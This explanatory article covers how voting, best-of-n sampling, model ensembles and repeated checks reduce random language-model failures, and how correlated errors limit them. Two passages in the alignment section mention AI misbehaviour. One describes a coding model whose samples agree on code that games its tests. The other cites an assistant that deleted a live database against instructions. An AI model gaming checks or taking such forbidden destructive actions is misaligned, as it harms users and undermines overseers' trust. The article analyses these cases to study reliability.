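# Reducing random AI failures by voting, repeated sampling and redundancy

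## Random failures, systematic failures and the ways to repeat work

Language models do not always give the same output for the same request, so a model that usually does a task correctly will still get it wrong on some runs. Engineers have long dealt with parts that fail occasionally by using redundancy, which means doing the work more than once and comparing the results. With AI models, this can mean voting among repeated answers, picking the best of many attempts, asking several models or checking the work again. How much these methods help depends largely on whether the failure changes from run to run or happens every time.

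Suppose someone gives a model the same scheduling puzzle ten times. The model correctly answers Thursday on seven runs, and answers Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday on one run each. They then ask it ten times how many days a tenant has to appeal an eviction order. The model answers thirty days on nine runs and twenty, the correct answer, on one.

The three misses on the puzzle are random failures, which appear on some runs of a task and not on others. Statisticians call the spread behind them variance. The thirty-day answer is a systematic failure, or bias in statistical terms, which recurs because the runs share a cause, perhaps an outdated statute in the model's training data. If the user keeps the most frequent of the ten answers to each question, they get the puzzle right and the appeal period wrong. Voting lowers the chance of a correct legal answer, from one in ten with a single run to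 almost zero.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a code editor.) An agent that always solves the same seven tasks out of ten scores 70%, and so does an agent that solves each of the ten on 70% of its runs. Repeating runs doesn't help the first agent, because it never solves the other three tasks, but its users can learn which three those are and do them by hand.

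Real agents show both patterns. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%. That leaves roughly 42% with mixed results and 22% with no successes. The 22% may include random failures as well as systematic ones, because an agent with a 5% chance of success on a task would still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

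### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A sample is one complete answer or attempt produced this way.

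A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next step, one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Agents have further chances to diverge. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) traces how sampling at each decision leads the same model to different sequences of tool calls, and finds 515 model-task pairs in which some runs succeeded and others failed.

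A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even at temperature 0. At that setting the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, the output should never change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of one open model at temperature 0 on a request to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The runs produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 runs placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order changed with how many requests the server was handling together. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

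Rounding differences this small matter only where the choice between tokens was already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and almost none near 0 or 1. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0 at all, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation.

Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't prevent errors. It hides the spread of possible answers without making the most likely one correct, so a wrong answer that appeared in six runs out of ten may now appear in all of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested temperature 0 on three smaller computer-use agents, using software that also removed the rounding differences. The share of tasks solved in three runs out of three rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6%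 for an agent using Qwen3-VL-8B. All three agents still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another, so something other than token sampling also varied.

Some of the remaining variation comes from outside the model. Web pages load differently, tools time out, and a database may return its columns in a new order. When the same researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%. Vague instructions also contribute. If a request has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that switches between them looks erratic. Rewriting the instructions to define success raised GPT-5's three-out-of-three rate from 45.4% to 57.6%. Keeping the original instructions but allowing up to five retries, with the agent told only that it had failed, raised the rate to 55.7%.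 Clearer instructions therefore helped GPT-5 about as much as retries did, but retries helped more for Kimi, another model in the study.

Changing the wording of a prompt (the text a model receives) can change whether the model answers correctly, even when the meaning stays the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases to benchmark questions without altering the right answers. It then split the variation in correctness into a part due to differences in difficulty between questions and a part due to changes in the wording of the same question. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the openly available models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits because the study ran each wording only once, so some of the variation attributed to wording may be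 sampling noise.

### Four ways to repeat work

A majority vote takes the answer given most often among several samples, even if that answer has less than half the votes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version for language models, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many lines of reasoning, and counted only the final answers. They hypothesized that sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while faulty ones reach different answers, as they do on the scheduling puzzle. The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often to that question, whether or not it is right.

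Best-of-n draws *n* samples and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest or accepts. The verifier may be a proof checker, a set of unit tests (small programs that test a piece of code), a trained scoring model or another AI model. Best-of-n can select a correct answer that would lose any vote, such as the lone "twenty days" if the verifier can look up the statute. Its weakness is that the verifier may accept a wrong answer (a false positive), and drawing more samples gives it more chances to do so.

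A developer can also put the question to several different models and combine their answers. An ensemble is any set of samples or models whose outputs are combined into one, and Wang and colleagues described self-consistency as a "self-ensemble" of a single model. Mixing models is meant to reduce mistakes that only one of them makes, so its value depends on error correlation, the degree to which models fail on the same cases or give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this by taking five samples from each of two models, comparing every sample from one with every sample from the other, and counting the pairs that share the same wrong answer. When correlation is high, the effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent votes that would be equally informative, can be far below the number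 cast.

Repeated checking means doing the work once and inspecting it several times. A model might review the same code change three times, or check the state of a long task after every step. A second check can catch a flaw that the first missed by chance, but further checks won't catch a kind of flaw that the checker never flags.

### What each kind of repetition averages over

Whether a failure counts as random depends on what changes between attempts. Suppose an odd phrase in a prompt leads a model to the same wrong answer every time. The failure is systematic across repeated samples of that prompt, but it shows up only once across twenty rewordings, so a vote among their answers removes it. Likewise, a false belief that one model acquired in its own training and other models lack is systematic across that model's samples but random across models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) note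 in *The Hot Mess of AI* that classical statistics measures variance by training the model again, with new data or a new random start, whereas they keep one model fixed and vary its sampling and the examples in its prompt. A quirk of a single training run therefore counts as variance under the classical method but as bias under theirs.

The arithmetic is simple. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides each source of variance by the number of times a design draws it afresh. For one task, with *M* models, *V* wordings and *R* repeats of each combination, and leaving out the terms for interactions between sources, the variance of the average result is

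$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{M\,V\,R}$$

Raising *R* shrinks only the last term. Sampling one model a thousand times with one prompt removes nearly all the sampling noise, but none of the variation due to the choice of model and prompt wording. An error shared by every model, wording and run produces no spread, so it does not appear in the formula and can be detected only by comparing the outputs with the right answer.

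| What someone draws again | What the repetition averages over | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one model with one prompt | Token sampling and rounding noise | Effects of the wording; whatever the model learned in training |
| Wordings of the prompt, same model | Quirks of phrasing, plus sampling noise | The model's training; ambiguity present in every wording |
| Runs in a fresh environment, same model | Chance differences in tool results, plus sampling noise | The model's training; faults that every environment contains |
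| Models | Mistakes peculiar to one model's training, plus sampling noise | Common training data; a wrongly specified objective |
| Readings by one checker | Chance misses in a single reading | Flaws the checker never flags |

Messing measured the sources of variation by having three AI judges rate 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and the wording of the judge's instructions for less than 0.5%. Noise between repeated calls was large for any single response but almost vanished from the average over all 141. He projected that three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% and take nine times as many calls as a single pass. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would take 120 times as many calls as a single pass and improve on that by only another 5%.

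Those proportions do not hold for other tasks. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and sampling each combination of model and prompt 100 times. Differences between repeated samples accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ideas' originality and 34% of the variation in their number. A developer therefore needs to run a small trial on the actual task before deciding what to repeat. Providers also update their models, which can change the answers over time. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, warns that this drift is systematic but can look like noise.

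Switching models can remove more errors than resampling, but some remain because different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) compares 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models agree more on wrong answers when they have the same developer or architecture, and also when they are more accurate.

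### Why the distinction matters for alignment

Much alignment research has been concerned with systematic failure, in which a system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Hägele and colleagues also consider that a system may have learned the right goal but fail to carry it out on some runs. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They measure the balance between the two kinds of failure with error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance rather than bias.

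They also trained small models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger ones learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The task is synthetic and has one well-defined objective, which makes it weak evidence about large commercial systems, but it does show that a model can learn an objective faster than it learns to pursue it reliably.

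Random and systematic failures need different remedies. If a model has the right objective but errs on some runs, votes, verifiers and second checks can remove many of the errors, and retraining it on a different objective would not address the problem. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Suppose developers reward a coding model for passing tests but want working software. Ten samples may then agree on code that games the tests, and a second model with the same reward may well agree with them. Best-of-n with those tests as the verifier would select for the fault, so somebody has to correct the objective itself.

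Even when failures are random, repetition helps only if it happens before the damage. A user can discard nine draft answers and lose only computing time, but an agent cannot undo a payment by sampling again. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A vote on the command before it ran might have prevented the deletion if most samples had chosen differently, but a single run is not enough to tell whether they would have.

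## What voting does when errors are independent

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how the size of a group affects the chance that its majority correctly answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty. His result applies to repeated samples from a language model if each sample counts as one voter.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

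Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one, and *p* is above one half. The votes are independent, so knowing whether one voter was right gives no information about whether the others were. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

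With *n* voters, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *k* correct votes. The powers of *p* and 1 − *p* give the probability of one particular pattern of right and wrong votes, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such patterns. If a model is right 70% of the time and votes three times, all three votes are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. Five votes raise this to 0.837 and eleven to 0.922.

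The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches *p*, the probability that each vote is correct, as the number of votes grows. If *p* is 0.7, a share below one half becomes increasingly unlikely.

That explains the limit, but not why every increase along the way helps. To see this, add two votes to an odd number already cast. They can change the result only if the existing majority rests on a single vote. Two correct votes rescue a majority that was wrong by one, and two incorrect votes overturn one that was right by one. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, writes the net effect as

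$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, so it determines whether extra votes raise or lower accuracy. At *p* = 0.7, the first extra pair of votes adds 0.084 to accuracy, the next adds 0.053 and the one after that adds 0.037. At *p* = 0.4, every extra pair lowers accuracy, which falls from 0.4 with one vote to 0.352 with three and 0.247 with eleven, and keeps falling towards zero. At *p* = 0.5, voting doesn't change accuracy. Liu also shows that an even number of votes, with ties settled by a coin toss, is exactly as accurate as the odd number before it, so adding a fourth vote to three doesn't improve accuracy.

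The error shrinks exponentially. When *p* is above one half,

$$\Pr(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

Because the bound squares the distance between *p* and one half, halving that distance quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee. At *p* = 0.7, the bound guarantees an error below 5% with 39 votes, though the exact formula shows that 17 are enough. At *p* = 0.51, the bound gives about 15,000 votes and the exact formula roughly 6,800. Enough votes will make the majority reliable even when the model is barely better than a coin toss, but few users would pay to run the model that many times.

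Votes can fail to be independent even when the voters never communicate. Jurors who never speak to each other may still all believe the same lying witness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry lists shared evidence, shared concepts and a hot courtroom among the common causes that make votes err together. Repeated samples from one model also share the prompt and everything the model learned in training. But for one question and one unchanging model, these are fixed, so *p* already includes their effect and only the random draw differs between samples. Independence is therefore a reasonable assumption in that case.

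However, *p* must now exceed one half on that particular question. A model that scores 70% on a test may have a 95% chance on one question and a 10% chance on another, and the theorem guarantees improvement only on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Votes are plausibly independent within a single case, but some cases will mislead nearly everybody. Across all cases, the voters may well be right more often than not, but their votes are correlated because a misleading case leads many of them to the wrong answer at once.

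### More than two possible answers

Most questions people ask language models have more than two possible answers. For these questions, the threshold of one half does not apply, and the correct answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer.

When there are only two possible answers, the model that is right 40% of the time does worse with voting. All its wrong votes go to the same answer, and three votes lower its accuracy to 0.352. If there are instead two wrong answers that each attract 30% of the samples, Liu's formula for this case shows that three votes raise accuracy to 0.424 (with ties broken at random), and that accuracy approaches 1 as votes are added. The model is still right only 40% of the time, but its wrong votes are now split, so the correct answer is the most common one. If there are *K* options and the wrong votes divide evenly among the incorrect ones, the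 model needs to be right only slightly more than one time in *K* for a large vote to succeed.

The law of large numbers also explains why a large vote settles on the modal answer, since each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof that, as the number of votes grows, the correct answer's chance of getting more votes than a given rival tends to 1 if it is more probable than the rival, to 0 if it is less probable, and to one half if the two are equally probable.

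How fast this happens depends on the margin, the gap between the probability of the modal answer and that of the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound that also covers self-consistency. With *A* possible answers, a margin of γ and *n* independent votes,

$$\Pr(\text{vote returns the modal answer}) \ge 1 - (A-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$$

Whether voting helps a model that is right 35% of the time depends on how its wrong answers are distributed. If thirteen wrong answers get 5% each, the margin is 0.30 in favour of the correct answer, and the bound guarantees that 200 votes will return it at least 99.8% of the time. If one wrong answer gets 40% and five others share the remaining 25%, the margin is 0.05 in favour of the leading wrong answer. Voting will eventually return that answer, but the bound needs about 5,000 votes to guarantee this with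 98.8% probability.

With few votes, the two cases are hard to tell apart. Three votes, with ties broken at random, raise accuracy from 0.35 to 0.42 in the scattered case and to 0.37 in the other. Accuracy rises slightly in the other case because a three-way split still gives the correct answer one chance in three. A developer who saw that small gain would be wrong to expect a larger one from three thousand votes on the same question.

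In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time, to choose among four verdicts on claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. On one claim it gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so more votes made the result more reliable. On another it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote would almost always pick the wrong one.

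As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting on a test approaches the share of questions for which the model's most likely (modal) answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this share the modal ceiling. It depends on the model, the prompt and the questions, and taking more samples doesn't change it.

### Averaging numerical estimates

When outputs are quantities, a user can average them instead of taking a vote. Suppose a model estimates the weight of a 2.0 kg parcel from a photograph, and its estimates have a mean of 2.2 kg and a standard deviation of 0.4 kg. Its bias is 0.2 kg, which squares to 0.04, and its variance is 0.4², or 0.16.

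Such errors are usually measured by squaring the distance between the estimate and the truth. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* (Domingos, 2000) gives the standard result that the expected squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and any noise in the true value itself. The parcel has one true weight, so the noise is zero and a single estimate has an expected squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

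Now average *E* independent estimates. The average still centres on 2.2 kg, so the bias does not change. The variance of a sum of *E* independent estimates is *E* times the variance of one, and dividing the sum by *E* divides its variance by *E*². The result is

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

Four samples reduce the error to 0.08 and sixteen reduce it to 0.05, but no number of samples brings it below 0.04. Going from one sample to sixteen removes 0.15 of the error, and all further samples together can remove at most another 0.01. To get below 0.04, the user has to find out why the model overestimates parcels. More photographs from the same misleading angle would not help, but a ruler in the picture might.

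Under this measure, averaging independent estimates never increases the expected error, even when the bias is large. This isn't guaranteed for a vote scored as right or wrong.

### When answers are scored right or wrong

Domingos extended bias and variance to answers that are either right or wrong. He defined a system's main prediction as the single answer that differs least on average from all the answers the system gives. This is the mean under squared error and the most common answer under right-or-wrong scoring. In the right-or-wrong case, the bias on a question is 0 if the most common answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong, and the variance is the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

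For a question with two possible answers and a fixed truth, this gives

$$\text{error rate} = \begin{cases} \text{variance} & \text{if the modal answer is correct} \\ 1 - \text{variance} & \text{if the modal answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A model that is right 70% of the time has a bias of 0 and a variance of 0.3, so all of its error comes from variance. A model that is right 40% of the time has a bias of 1 and a variance of 0.4. Its error rate is 0.6 because it departs from its usual wrong answer on 40% of runs. Voting removes variance in both cases, so the first model's error falls from 0.3 towards 0, while the second's rises from 0.6 towards 1.

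When there are more than two possible answers, a sample that differs from a wrong most common answer can also be wrong. On the AVeriTeC claim that GPT-3.5 usually got wrong, 44% of its samples differed from the most common verdict, but only 34% of all samples were correct, and the other 10% gave a different wrong verdict.

Domingos measured variance in the classical way, across models trained on different data, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated samples. He used it to explain why, in older machine learning, very unstable methods such as decision trees often performed well. Their instability reduced their accuracy on questions they would usually get right, but offset part of that loss by producing some correct answers on questions they would usually get wrong. He also connected it to bagging, a 1990s technique in which a developer trains many models on random resamplings of the same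 data and lets them vote. The statistician Leo Breiman had shown that bagging makes a learner nearly optimal on cases where its most frequent answer is already correct, which are exactly the cases with no bias in Domingos's terms.

### Tests that mix easy and hard questions

Real tests contain questions of both kinds, and their combined score can change oddly as votes are added. In one of Liu's example mixtures, the model's accuracy per vote is 0.8 on 60% of the questions and 0.3 on the other 40%. The accuracies below are for a test of two-answer questions with this mixture and follow from the binomial formula.

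| Votes per question | Accuracy on the easier 60% | Accuracy on the harder 40% | Accuracy on the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.624 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.630 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.078 | 0.624 |
| 21 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.610 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

The score rises, peaks at five votes, then falls back to its starting value of 0.600. The exact match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. As the number of votes grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the model is right more than half the time.

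Accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly with more votes because 0.8 is well above one half, and by eleven votes it has almost no room left to rise. Accuracy on the harder questions starts at 0.3, which is closer to one half, so it takes more votes to reach its limit and keeps falling after the gains on the easier questions have nearly stopped. Going from one vote to three adds 0.058 to the total score through the easier questions and subtracts 0.034 through the harder ones. By the step from five votes to seven, the losses are very slightly larger than the gains.

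Chen and colleagues analysed this rise and fall and looked for it in practice. They collected 400 answers per question from GPT-3.5 on four multiple-choice benchmarks, then drew from those answers repeatedly to simulate votes of different sizes. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. It rose steadily on questions where the most common answer was correct and fell steadily on the others. They also tested a variant in which the model first reviewed its own answers and discarded those it judged wrong. On a set of high-school physics questions, accuracy fell and then rose with this variant, but rose and then fell with the plain vote.

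For a test with two levels of difficulty, they derived a formula for the best number of votes. Let α be the share of easier questions, *p*₁ the accuracy on them and *p*₂ the accuracy on the harder ones. If accuracy rises at first and *p*₂ is closer to one half than *p*₁ is, the peak lies near

$$n^* = 2\,\frac{\ln\!\left[\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right]}{\ln\!\left[\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right]}$$

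The test in the table gives 5.96, and in the exact calculation five and seven votes are within 0.0001 of each other. Chen and colleagues report that the formula gave the best number of votes in all 15 of their simulated mixtures. Those simulations had the two-level structure that the formula assumes, so they confirm the algebra more than the formula's usefulness on real questions, whose difficulty varies continuously. For real benchmarks, the researchers fitted a more flexible curve to accuracy at a few numbers of votes, and on AVeriTeC it closely predicted accuracy at the others.

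A rise followed by a fall is one of several possible patterns. Liu constructs five sets of questions on which a model scores 75% with a single vote. If the model is always right on three-quarters of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. If its accuracy is 0.9 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 30%, its score peaks at about 79% with five votes and then declines to 70% as more are added. On another set, the score dips to about 74% at five votes before climbing to 79%. A developer who planned to use hundreds of votes but tested only up to five would make the wrong decision in both of the last two cases.

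Liu also gives a condition under which more votes never lower the score. It pairs each level of accuracy above one half with the level equally far below it, such as 0.7 with 0.3, and requires the upper level in every pair to have at least as many questions as the lower one. The test in the table fails this condition because it has many questions at 0.3 and none at 0.7. The condition is far more realistic than Condorcet's assumption because it allows some questions on which the model is usually wrong, but it does not guarantee, as his does, that a large enough vote is always right.

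Single-vote accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of which model will do better after a vote. A model that gets the same 75% of two-answer questions right on every run gains nothing from repetition. A model with a 70% chance of getting each question right starts behind but reaches 92% with eleven votes. Liu's earlier paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), reports that on two datasets of sentence pairs, a model with lower single-call accuracy overtook another after voting.

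To find out in advance, a developer needs several answers to each question and an answer key. Asking each question once reveals only the average accuracy. Asking it twice also reveals how often both answers are right, which indicates how much accuracy varies between questions. In general, *J* answers per question are enough to work out the accuracy of any odd-sized vote up to *J*, provided there are enough questions to keep the sampling error small. Liu proves that two sets of questions can produce identical results in the trial and still differ in accuracy under votes larger than *J*. Adding more questions does not fix this, so the developer has to ask each one more times or make an assumption about how difficulty is distributed.

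### What a vote needs before it can work

All of these results assume that a program can match and count the answers. Numerical answers need some care, since "0.5" and "1/2" should count as the same vote. Essays and computer programs are harder to match. Ten working programs for the same task may all differ in their text, which makes the vote a ten-way tie. A developer can sometimes avoid this by comparing what the programs do on the same inputs, but must then decide which differences matter. For this reason, Chen and colleagues restricted their analysis to tasks with a small number of possible answers and left chat and essay writing as open questions.

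Jury theorems also require a fact that makes one answer correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry treats this as their central commitment, whether the voters are judges or members of a parliament. If a user asks a model a hundred times for the best city to live in, the vote will select the city the model is most likely to name. The formulas above give the probability of that outcome quite accurately, but they don't measure whether the user would be happy there.

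When a question has a correct answer, voting finds it only if the model gives that answer more often than any other, which cannot be determined from the votes alone. A lead of 95 votes to 5 is very strong evidence of which answer the model gives most often, but it is evidence that the answer is correct only to the extent that someone has checked the model's most frequent answers to similar questions and found them right.

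## What correlated errors do to a vote

Condorcet's formula assumes that each vote is independent evidence. When voters tend to be wrong on the same questions, each additional vote partly repeats the earlier ones. AI agents often share training data, biases from alignment training and misleading cues in the prompt, all of which can make them err together, according to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

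### How many votes the votes are worth

A vote scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each of *N* voters is right with probability *p*, each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation *r* between two voters is the covariance of their scores divided by that variance. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always both right or both wrong.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are *N* voters and *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of correct votes has a variance of *N p*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1) *r p*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

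$$\text{Var}(\text{share correct}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\,r\bigr]$$

If some pairs are more closely correlated than others, *r* is the average over all pairs. With independent votes the bracket equals 1. Correlated votes therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones, and that number is the effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

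With a correlation *r* of 0.3, 25 votes are equivalent to 25/8.2, or about 3, independent votes. A hundred votes are equivalent to 3.26, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than 1/*r*, which is 3.33. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 25 votes to the equivalent of about 11 and sets a ceiling of 20.

### Independent on one question, correlated across many

Repeated samples from one model are independent on a single question but correlated across a whole test, because questions vary in difficulty. If an observer doesn't know how hard a question is, one wrong answer suggests that it is hard and that the other samples are more likely to be wrong too.

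In the mixed test from the previous section, the model errs on 20% of samples for the easier 60% of questions and on 70% of samples for the harder 40%. For someone who doesn't know how hard a randomly chosen question is, a sample has a 40% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the question is probably one of the harder ones, and the chance that a second sample on the same question is also wrong rises to 55%. For someone who already knew the question was easy, the chance would have stayed at 20%.

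Write *t*(*x*) for the probability that a sample is wrong on question *x*. Two samples on the same question are both wrong with probability *t*(*x*)², which averages 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.22 over the test. Independent errors at a rate of 40% would coincide with probability 0.16. The covariance is the difference, 0.06, and dividing by 0.4 × 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.25. In general,

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(t)}{E[t]\,(1-E[t])}$$

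where *E* stands for the average over questions. The correlation between samples is therefore a measure of how unevenly the model's errors fall across questions. If every question were equally hard for the model, *r* would be 0.

On this test, the share of correct votes on a randomly chosen question has a variance of 0.18/*N* + 0.06. Taking more samples shrinks the first term, which comes from sampling, but not the 0.06, which comes from the mixture of questions.

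For a user who wants to find the answer a model gives most often to one particular question, 25 samples count as 25 independent samples. The correlation matters when the user is judging how far to trust agreement on a question of unknown difficulty. If five samples all agree on a two-answer question from the mixed test, a user who assumed five independent votes with 60% accuracy would calculate an 88% chance that they are right. The actual chance is 75%, because all five samples are wrong 17% of the time on a harder question, compared with 1% under the user's assumption.

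The effective number of votes measures the spread of the votes and can be a poor guide to the majority's accuracy. The mixed test has a correlation of 0.25, which allows up to four effective votes. Yet voting on that test reaches at most 63.0% accuracy, less than the 64.8% that three independent voters would reach if each were 60% accurate.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams independently write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Engineers hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

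Unlike a language model, a faulty program normally fails every time the same conditions recur. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that its failures in service still occur at random, because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. The program's probability of failure is the chance that the next input is one it cannot handle.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input *x*, let *t*(*x*) be the share of them whose version would fail on it. If a customer picks two versions at random, both fail on input *x* with probability *t*(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that arrive in use,

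$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = (E[t])^2 + \text{Var}(t) \;\ge\; (E[t])^2$$

The right-hand side is what independent failures would give. Equality holds only if *t* is the same for every input, apart from inputs that have no chance of arriving. Because some inputs are harder for everyone, programs written by teams in complete isolation will still fail together more often than chance. A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent. Versions that rarely fail will still tend to fail together if their failures are concentrated on a few difficult inputs. Failures would be independent if every version failed 40% of the time on every input.

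The emergency shutdown software for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally required to fail no more than once per 10,000 demands, according to Littlewood and his co-authors. Engineers could try to meet that requirement with two programs, each failing on one demand in 100 and each able to shut the reactor down alone. If the programs failed independently, both would fail on one demand in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of all demands are difficult, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on those and never fails on the rest. Each program would still fail on one demand in 100, but both would fail on one in 1,000, ten times as often as the requirement allows.

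The correlation in this example is only 0.09, but when failures are rare, even a correlation this small can account for most of the joint failures. A majority vote of three such versions would fail on about one demand in 360, which is better than a single version but far worse than the one in 3,400 expected if the versions failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee also derived the failure rate for a vote of any odd number of versions by applying the binomial formula to each input separately and then averaging over inputs, as in the whole-test column for the mixed test. They assumed that the voting mechanism never fails, and they counted a system failure whenever most versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Because they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together, they built the model on the whole function *t*.

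Their model assumes that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalized it to versions developed by different methods. If method A has failure probabilities *t*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and method B has *t*<sub>B</sub>(*x*), one version from each gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[t_A t_B] = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \text{Cov}(t_A, t_B)$$

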